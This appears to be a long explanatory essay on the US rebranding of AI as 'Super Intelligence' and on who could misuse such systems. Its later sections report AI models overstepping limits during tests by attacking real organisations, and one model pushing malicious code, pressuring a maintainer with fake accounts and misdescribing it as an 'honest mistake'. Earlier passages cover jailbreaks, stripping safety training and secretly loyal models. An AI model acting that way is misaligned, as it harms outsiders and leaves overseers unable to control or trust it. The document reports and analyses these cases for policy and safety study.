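Donald Trump has objected to the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he said AI was not artificial but "pure genius" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). He tried "supreme intelligence" that December. On 19 September 2026 he polled his followers on superior, extreme and supreme intelligence, and three days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States had settled on "Super Intelligence". In another online vote, "super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Trump's order cites no other consultation.

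Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that "superintelligence" was already a term of art. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, some experts consider the name more aspirational than accurate.

*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September, the same day technology executives signed a separate accord that also used the term "Super Intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

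The order renamed AI as SI but kept the existing legal definition, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters meet this definition, as do satnavs that predict when a driver will arrive. The U.S. Code separately describes machine learning as one application of AI, which implies that a program can be AI without learning anything. Since September, the federal term for superintelligence has therefore included some programs that are too simple to learn.

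The order also gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a better definition. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, he had to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of SI and address whether existing laws that refer to AI should change. No proposal appears to have become public by 6 December, when Giella was still giving the borrowed definition. Kratsios may have met the deadline anyway, since he could submit a draft to the White House without publishing it.

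Any definition he chooses will have drawbacks. If SI stays as broad as AI, federal law will have no separate term for machines that far exceed people, at a time when some members of Congress are trying to regulate them. If he narrows SI to such machines and Congress replaces "AI" with "SI" throughout the statutes, those laws will no longer cover most ordinary AI. A rule about software that screens job applications, for instance, would cover only software smarter than any human recruiter. The simplest solution would be to keep both terms and define each separately, but Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy".

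Giella found that agencies were mostly following the order, though unevenly. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, its AI supply chain initiative, calls it a flagship effort on Super Intelligence but then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but six of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. On 13 November, during a nationwide halt to flights, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be the cause. Mullin corrected the word, possibly as a joke, before answering.

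This is more than a nuisance because not everyone has to switch. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and many of the leading AI companies are in California. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), warned that federal terms may also diverge from international standards and companies' own compliance rules. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that had reached or nearly reached the "high bar of super intelligence".

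The confusion would matter most in a law about superintelligence itself. On 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. Under the new federal sense of the word, a ban on superintelligence would cover spam filters. The bill avoids this by including its own definition, but because of the word "or", that definition would include a program that could only design viruses, if one of them could kill everybody. That may be sensible in a safety law, where the harm matters more than the program's intelligence, but it is far from what Good and Bostrom meant.

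Trump has expressed a concern close to Son's. According to Giella, he said on 4 December that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people had to be a little careful with that.

### How close the models of late 2026 are

The AI models of late 2026 are hard to classify under these definitions because they do some of the most difficult intellectual work there is and still fail at ordinary office tasks. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues assessed the proof and objected that it did not properly credit the human work it rests on. In November, a research system running an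 unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

That same November the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models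 reached the level of a contractor.

The main reason for the contrast is probably that proofs are easier to check than reports. A program such as Lean can verify a proof line by line, so a model can make thousands of bad attempts and keep the one that works. Nobody has a program that can tell a good research report from a mediocre one, and a model that ranks its own mediocre report above better ones can't do the checking itself. The comparison is also not quite equal, because unreleased models running for days produced some of the proofs, while Epoch AI tested publicly available models. The unreleased models might do better at office work, but they would have to do much better to far exceed the best people at it.

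| Definition | What it requires | Do the models of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity | No |
| Bostrom | Greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains | No |
| AGI | About as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks | Disputed |
| Son | 10,000 times as intelligent as the cleverest person | Impossible to test |
| Sanders and Casar | Exceeds human cognition across domains, or could destroy humanity | No on the first part, unknown on the second |
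| Executive Order 14434 | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Yes, and so does a spam filter |

A single failed report disqualifies the models as superintelligent under Good's definition. Bostrom's definition allows exceptions, but writing reports and judging what matters are too large a part of intellectual work to be treated as an exception.

AGI is harder to judge because it depends on which person the models have to match. Most people could not do Epoch AI's tasks to its standard either, and almost nobody can prove a theorem that has defeated specialists for years. The best models are probably better than a randomly chosen adult at most intellectual tasks done at a computer, but they often fall short of a trained professional in each field, usually on the parts of the job that are hardest to check.

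None of this shows that superintelligence is far away. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tests on coding and optimisation, and that they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The models are furthest ahead in mathematics and programming, and progress in AI depends heavily on both. Under Good's argument, a machine that was better than people at designing AI would be enough to start the process, even if it was still poor at other tasks, such as writing reports.

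### Son's sentence under each meaning

In the research sense of "superintelligence", Son's warning means that an AI far more capable than the best people at nearly everything would be super dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. This is hard to deny, because such an AI would be better than any expert at breaking into computers, persuading voters and designing weapons, and an owner with bad aims could use it for all three. But the warning includes no date, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2080 could agree with it and see no need to act now. Its urgency depends on the evidence about timing. The length of tasks AI can complete is doubling several times a year, so it would be reckless to assume that governments have decades.

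In Son's own sense of the word, the danger sounds greater and, by his forecast, is less than two years away. But goldfish can't control people, and if the gap between people and the machine were really as wide as his goldfish comparison implies, it is not obvious that anyone could control the machine, whether their intentions were good or bad. So either the comparison exaggerates the gap or his warning about "the wrong hands" understates the problem.

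If Son meant superintelligence in the American government's sense, he was saying only that AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands. That is already true of some systems but not of others, such as satnavs. This reading of his warning is the most urgent, because the dangerous systems already exist, but also the least dramatic. Saying this beside Kratsios would have been awkward, because if Super Intelligence means all AI, Son's call for countries to join together to control it was very like what Trump had rejected at the UN two weeks earlier as a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

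Son almost certainly did not mean it that way. He was using the word long before Washington adopted it, and according to Constantin, he said superintelligence "can become" dangerous, which fits a machine that does not exist yet better than the chatbots of October 2026. A minister in the hall who had just endorsed a declaration about Super Intelligence could easily have thought he meant products already on sale. That minister might then tighten the rules on fraud, which would be useful but would do little to prepare for the machine Son was describing.

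## Who the wrong hands would be, and how they would get it

Son's warning relies on an argument that people have long made about dangerous technologies. Applied to superintelligence, it has four premises.

1. A very capable AI does what its holder directs.
2. Some holders would direct it to do great harm.
3. Those holders could obtain one.
4. Other people, even with similar systems, could not prevent the harm.

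If all four premises are true, misuse of a superintelligence could be catastrophic. The problem would be much smaller if dangerous people could never get one, or if defenders could reliably stop them. Nobody can test the premises on a superintelligence yet, but existing models provide some evidence on each.

How obedient a model is depends on what kind of access someone has to it. A paying customer can only send requests, and the company that runs the model can train it to refuse some of them, watch for abuse and close accounts. Somebody with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. *BadLlama* describes how Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models in 2023 for less than $200. So for anyone who has the weights of a current model, the first premise is close to the truth. Models also sometimes do harm nobody asked for, as in the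 three break-ins that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes, but that is loss of control rather than misuse.

Customers now find it harder to get past a model's refusals than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a way round the safeguards of every model it tried. But its experts needed ten minutes to do this for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

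### Criminals and terrorists

Son's warning fits the few people who want mass death better than it fits most criminals, who want money and would gain little from a catastrophe. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. It had also spent years trying to make biological weapons and failed, despite having trained scientists and plenty of money. A very capable AI would supply the skill that such a group lacks.

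AI models already help novices a lot with written and computer-based biology tasks. For the system card of Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards off, scored 63%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on difficult computer-based biology problems as novices without them.

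AI's help is much less obvious in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do basic virology tasks either with AI models or with only the internet. Its paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

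Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models are also more than a year old. At most, the trial shows that in 2025 a chatbot did not turn beginners into competent virologists. That is reassuring about Aum's successors, but it is little evidence of what a superintelligence could do, or of how much a chatbot could help a trained scientist who needs help with only one difficult step.

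### Hostile states

States have far more skill and money than any sect, and a few are building their own frontier models. States are also easier to deter, because their enemies can retaliate against their territory and population. But a government might not be deterred if it expected a superintelligence to disable its enemies' weapons before they could retaliate.

Hackers working for a state have already used AI on a large scale. In November 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). By Anthropic's estimate the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made only a handful of decisions in each attack. The hackers got past its refusals by posing as security testers. The model evidently saved them a great deal of labour, but only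 a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

Models have improved at hacking since then. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. One test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Nobody was defending the network, so a real company would have been a harder target.

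In June an American official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems during a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. By one account, the model did this in hours rather than weeks. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that this would be evidence of speed, not of a break-in. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported one specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own models were pure hype. Anthropic does gain from a reputation for building powerful models responsibly, but AISI has nothing to sell, and its results support the same conclusion.

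The National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of America's electronic spying, had permission to use Mythos on classified networks. An official in Beijing would probably name the NSA among the first examples of the wrong hands.

### The owners themselves

The wrong hands could be those of the company or government that already owns the superintelligence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines this danger. It starts from the premise that seizing a country has always required many helpers, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners failed to take power in Moscow partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The paper describes three ways AI could remove the need for helpers.

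The simplest way for a leader to get around people who could refuse an illegal order is to replace them with AI. A head of state orders AI systems that obey the leader personally rather than the law, and puts them in the army, the police and the ministries. As the systems take over more jobs, fewer people remain who could refuse. By the time the leader cancels an election, the leader needs hardly anyone's cooperation to do it.

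A chief executive or a few engineers at a lab could also build a secret loyalty into a model, training it to serve them while appearing to obey everyone. If that model then did most of the work of training its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Governments would buy those later models for their armed forces without knowing about the loyalty. The plotters might need only a small share of those forces, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when the rest of the army hesitated.

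The paper's remaining route is exclusive access, in which AI speeds up AI research, one lab pulls far ahead, and its leaders keep the strongest model for themselves. They can then put millions of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design, while the government and the public use a much weaker one.

Auditors can find hidden loyalties, at least in simple cases. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model as a customer would, failed. Outside auditors might therefore catch a secret loyalty if the owner gives them that kind of access, which an owner planning a coup would try to avoid.

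None of these coups could happen with the models of late 2026. Armies still consist mostly of people, the leading labs are close to one another in ability, and thousands of employees would have to miss what their managers were doing. But these obstacles apply to current models, and a superintelligence could by definition do nearly all the intellectual work of the officials it replaced. Coups also depend less on bad intentions than terrorism does, because a leader may sincerely believe the country needs him to stay in charge.

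Davidson and colleagues recommend audits of AI systems for secret loyalties and rules that make the systems refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. They also want several independent institutions to have access to the strongest models, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier.

### Stealing the weights

An outsider who stole the weights would have the whole model without the safeguards. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels for weights in a 2024 report for the American research institute RAND. Each level is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

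| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

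The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack a lab, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's security company. When an interim version of the report came out in 2023, Nevo told VentureBeat that AI models could well be very important to national security within two years. Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign about two years later.

Labs do not publish which security level they have reached, as the speaker noted in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic came closest to doing so in May 2025, when it tightened its protection of model weights. It said it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not its most sophisticated insiders or any state that singled it out, which is roughly SL3. The leading labs have probably improved since, but so have the AI tools that attackers can use, and nothing public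 suggests that any lab could withstand a top-priority attack by a major state.

The size of a model's weights helps the defenders. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours. If the lab limits outgoing traffic from the computers that store them to a thousandth of that speed, the theft takes 185 days, which gives the lab much more time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was introducing limits of this kind.

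### Insiders and contractors

Four days before Son's speech, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not say what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. The device's contents were encrypted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), so the public does not know what it captured. The charge is unproven, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

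The other intrusion that month reached more information. On 26 October the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through software that other companies supply for tasks such as sales and personnel. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The systems also held contact details for some customers and partners, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the source code or the weights.

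Cathedral sells AI security tools and benefits from alarm, while Anthropic would like customers to stay calm, so each has a reason to slant its account. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, which the 12-hour figure apparently leaves out. It also said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post, thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. A US official worried that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

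Neither case shows that the weights are safe. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's rules for outside testers and is not reported to have tried to get them. The know-how that makes models better is also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this know-how, some of which a person can give away in a brief conversation or pick up from a glance at a screen. A limit on outgoing traffic doesn't prevent that. An executive meeting room and a company's internal messages are good places to look for such know-how. A rival government with enough chips might learn more from a year of such conversations than from a stolen model that will be out of date in months.

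### Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy a stronger model without a break-in by using distillation. It sends the model a huge number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the answers include reasoning steps, the new model can learn those too. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but much cheaper to make than a model of the same quality built from scratch.

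In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) over millions of exchanges since late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Some of the companies hid their location behind middlemen known as "transfer stations", or shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Moonshot allegedly took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

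The agencies present distillation as the core of these companies' work, not a supplement to it. Their evidence is hard to judge, and parts of it look careless. They say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The models Moonshot allegedly distilled include one whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cited two people familiar with Chinese developers who called distillation one factor among several in China's progress. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is one, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

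In this case the companies obtained the models' answers, and through them some of the models' skill, but nobody took any weights. This still weakens any plan to keep a powerful AI in a few hands, because every company that sells access to a model also supplies material for training other models. The agencies advise American labs to share information about suspicious accounts and to slightly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm honest customers who happen to behave like distillers.

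### Open weights and paid access

The developer of an open-weight model puts the file online, where anyone can download it, and nobody can take it back afterwards. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. If they are about seven months behind, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies that they can complete tasks about a quarter as long as the best closed models can. A dangerous ability that first appears in a lab will become generally available after that lag, unless developers stop publishing weights or find a way to leave the ability out.

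Developers may be able to keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and their other abilities barely declined. They could still use the information if someone supplied it in a request. A superintelligence might also work out the missing facts, so this method seems best suited to models well below that level.

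As another precaution before releasing open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI's staff retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The test was sensible, and its result suggests that releasing the weights did little harm. As open-weight models improve, such tests should more often lead to a decision not to publish.

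The easiest way to get access is to pay for it. The Chinese hackers of 2025 used an ordinary service and gave a false story, so they didn't need to steal a model's weights. But a company can cut off a customer, as Anthropic did once it discovered the campaign. Misuse through a paid service is probably the most common kind, but also the easiest to stop.

### Whether defenders could keep up

The premise that other people could not prevent the harm is the most doubtful of the four, at least in cybersecurity. Defenders can run a model on their own code before attackers see the finished product. When Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, tried Mythos, its researchers felt "vertigo", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026). Mozilla said it had fixed 271 weaknesses that the model had found in a single version of Firefox. Criminals with a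 similar model can no longer use those weaknesses. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, expects AI to speed up both attack and defence, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

Firefox is a favourable example, though, because it has expert staff and updates itself on users' computers. A hospital may run equipment whose maker went out of business years ago, and nobody will fix its software, however quickly a model finds the flaw. Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because even if an AI designed a vaccine in an afternoon, factories would need months to make enough of it. Defenders would do better to prevent such an attack, for instance by having companies that make DNA to order check what their customers request.

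The defenders also need to get the best model first. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 large technology firms in April 2026 for this reason, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. It has since made the arrangement permanent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A hospital's security team can thus use Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own network, while Fable should refuse a stranger who asks for the same help. The split may also limit distillation, since a company that trains its model on Fable's answers gets few on the most dangerous subjects.

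Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to vetted users, but a small group from a private online forum was using it almost as soon as it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's web address from what it knew of Anthropic's habits, some of which it had learned from an earlier leak at another firm. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The Next Web observed that the group had exploited a gap between Anthropic and its suppliers more than it had broken Anthropic's security. Forty firms have approved access, and counting all their contractors, that is already a large number of people.

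Vetting also raises the question of who decides which customers get access. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to disable Mythos, and parts of the NSA that had been using it lost access. The government lifted its export controls on Mythos and Fable soon afterwards, once Anthropic had added safeguards. A government can evidently overrule a company's choice of customers within days. This is useful for correcting a company's bad choices, but it is dangerous because the government could also choose badly.

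All these defences assume that the two sides have comparable systems. If one holder's superintelligence were far ahead of everyone else's, defenders would have no similar model to help them find the flaws first. The defences therefore work well against misuse by criminals, who are usually months behind the leading labs, but poorly against misuse by the owner of the strongest system.

### The old dispute over openness

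OpenAI said in its founding announcement of December 2015 that AI should be "broadly and evenly distributed". Elon Musk, one of its founders, told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had superior powers. Altman added that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones. He expected many AIs to restrain bad ones in the same way, and worried more about a "Dr. Evil" who had the only powerful AI.

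Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a Dr. Good, who takes time to make an AI safe, and a Dr. Amoral, who does not. If all research is public, Dr. Amoral can copy Dr. Good's research, skip the safety work and finish first. That would be disastrous if AI advanced from modest ability to superintelligence within days or weeks, because the first system would then be too far ahead for others to contain. Alexander accepted that openness made more sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control.

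His essay had some effect. OpenAI later published a January 2016 email in which Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, discussed the essay's argument with the other founders. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said everyone should benefit from the results but it was fine not to share the science, and Musk replied, "Yup."

A little arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. If each holder of a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance per year of using it for great harm, the chance that at least one of ten holders does so is about 1% a year. With 1,000 holders the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 such misuse is almost certain. The ten may be worse than average, since people who reach the top of powerful organisations tend to like power. But even if each of them is ten times as likely to misuse the system, the chance rises only to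 about 10% a year.

Wide release therefore makes misuse by somebody much more likely, so it can be the safer policy only if it also makes each case much less harmful. Musk and Altman were in effect betting that it would. They may be partly right about hacking, because defenders can repair software on a large scale. The bet looks bad for biological weapons, since one success could kill a great many people before anyone responded. Tight control is the better policy for abilities of that kind, but it increases the need for someone to be able to stop the few people who keep them.

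### What would make hands right

Good intentions are not enough, because nobody can check them and the holder of a superintelligence may be replaced. A better test is whether others can stop a holder who turns out to be wrong. Democracies have three traditional ways to stop someone powerful, and each has problems when applied to AI.

Courts can punish or forbid misuse, as long as somebody finds out and the government is willing to enforce the ruling. Elections let voters remove a bad leader, but a four-year presidential term is a long time at the current pace of AI. Divided control works faster because several people must agree before anyone can act, just as launching an American nuclear missile takes two officers. However, it delays action in an emergency, and it fails if the same person can appoint both officers.

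OpenAI, where Son has invested most, passes only part of this test. It is subject to American law but does not answer to voters. Control of it is divided on paper, because a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the company that builds the models. But when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

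Unlike a company, a government can be voted out, but it also commands the army, and the first route to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe is through the army. Moving a superintelligence from a company to the state would therefore replace one danger with another. A more promising arrangement would have a company run the system, outside auditors examine its weights and training data, and a legislature hold the power to shut it down. SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI, so it could not impose this alone, but Son could argue for the auditors. It is hard to call OpenAI the right hands until it has a check that its chief executive cannot undo within a week.

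## Whether a superintelligence would be in anyone's hands

A superintelligence would be dangerous in anyone's hands if it behaved like the AI models in the recent breaches that Bloomberg mentioned alongside Son's remark. Developers or their testers were running those models, which did things that none of these people wanted. Son's phrase "the wrong hands" assumes that the effects of superintelligence depend on who has it.

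### The breaches of 2026

The best-documented breaches happened during tests of hacking ability. In a typical test, a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Some models went outside the simulation and attacked real organisations.

Anthropic disclosed three such cases on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them online. In the worst case, by Anthropic's account, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it identified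 the accounts as real. When Anthropic re-ran that case from earlier points, the model usually continued, so it was probably luck that it stopped the first time.

An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report on the case quoted almost none of the model's reasoning, unlike a parallel report by METR and Redwood Research. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, and in September Google said one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Six days before Son spoke, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that a new OpenAI model made unsanctioned attacks more often than its predecessors, though only in simulations.

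By 4 October, four of the leading American developers had each had at least one case. The disclosures had already rattled policymakers, according to The Record. AISI, the British government's testing institute, also had a case. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that AISI said its case pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape". AISI meant that harm could now come from agents exceeding their instructions as well as from people misusing agents.

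### A test that reached a real developer

AISI's case is the best one to examine closely because the institute and Anthropic investigated it separately and published on the same day, 23 October. AISI was testing how well models could attack a simulated network. To see everything they could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Seven models made 122 attempts, and in ten of these a model acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

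In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried to solve the exercise by permitted means and failed. It then guessed that the target network used software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project there that was unrelated to the test and maintained by a real person. The model submitted a change containing malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

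An outside developer read the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called this an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, then tried to put the malicious code back, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer never approved the change, and the model kept trying until the run reached its length limit. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained the activity within about an hour, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute found no real-world harm. XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic rated the case about as serious as its own incident involving the Python library.

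The developer Simon Willison found all this "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and the missing filters. He is right that AISI should have foreseen it. But the institute had asked for an attack on a simulated network, and the model attacked a stranger. A model that behaves well only while filters stop it from misbehaving isn't really under anyone's control. The test was also partly at fault, because the instructions in some versions prohibited using a part of the network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with that flaw.

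### Whether the model knew

Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the people it was attacking were simulated characters in the exercise. If it believed this, the case was mostly a misunderstanding. In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

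To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the case without internet access in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or preparations for it, in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 replays.

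They also stopped the replay and asked the model about the situation. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Even after answering correctly, it could still do the wrong thing when it returned to the task.

The model's arguments that the maintainer was fake were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument. In 90% of its answers, the model cited as evidence a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, even though the date was correct. It also argued that a proper test would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a real stranger. Each of these errors supported carrying on, and the researchers call the pattern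 motivated reasoning.

Anthropic reached a similar view of its own cases. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the history of the task, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In July the company had said its incidents looked closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that assessment and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

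The cause is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training has favoured models that reason towards whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Anthropic found some biased reasoning in its training records, but the amount did not grow during training, which counts against the idea that its training tasks directly rewarded such reasoning.

### Whether newer models are better

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios in which the assigned target was hard to reach and an outsider's software offered a way around the difficulty.

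| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
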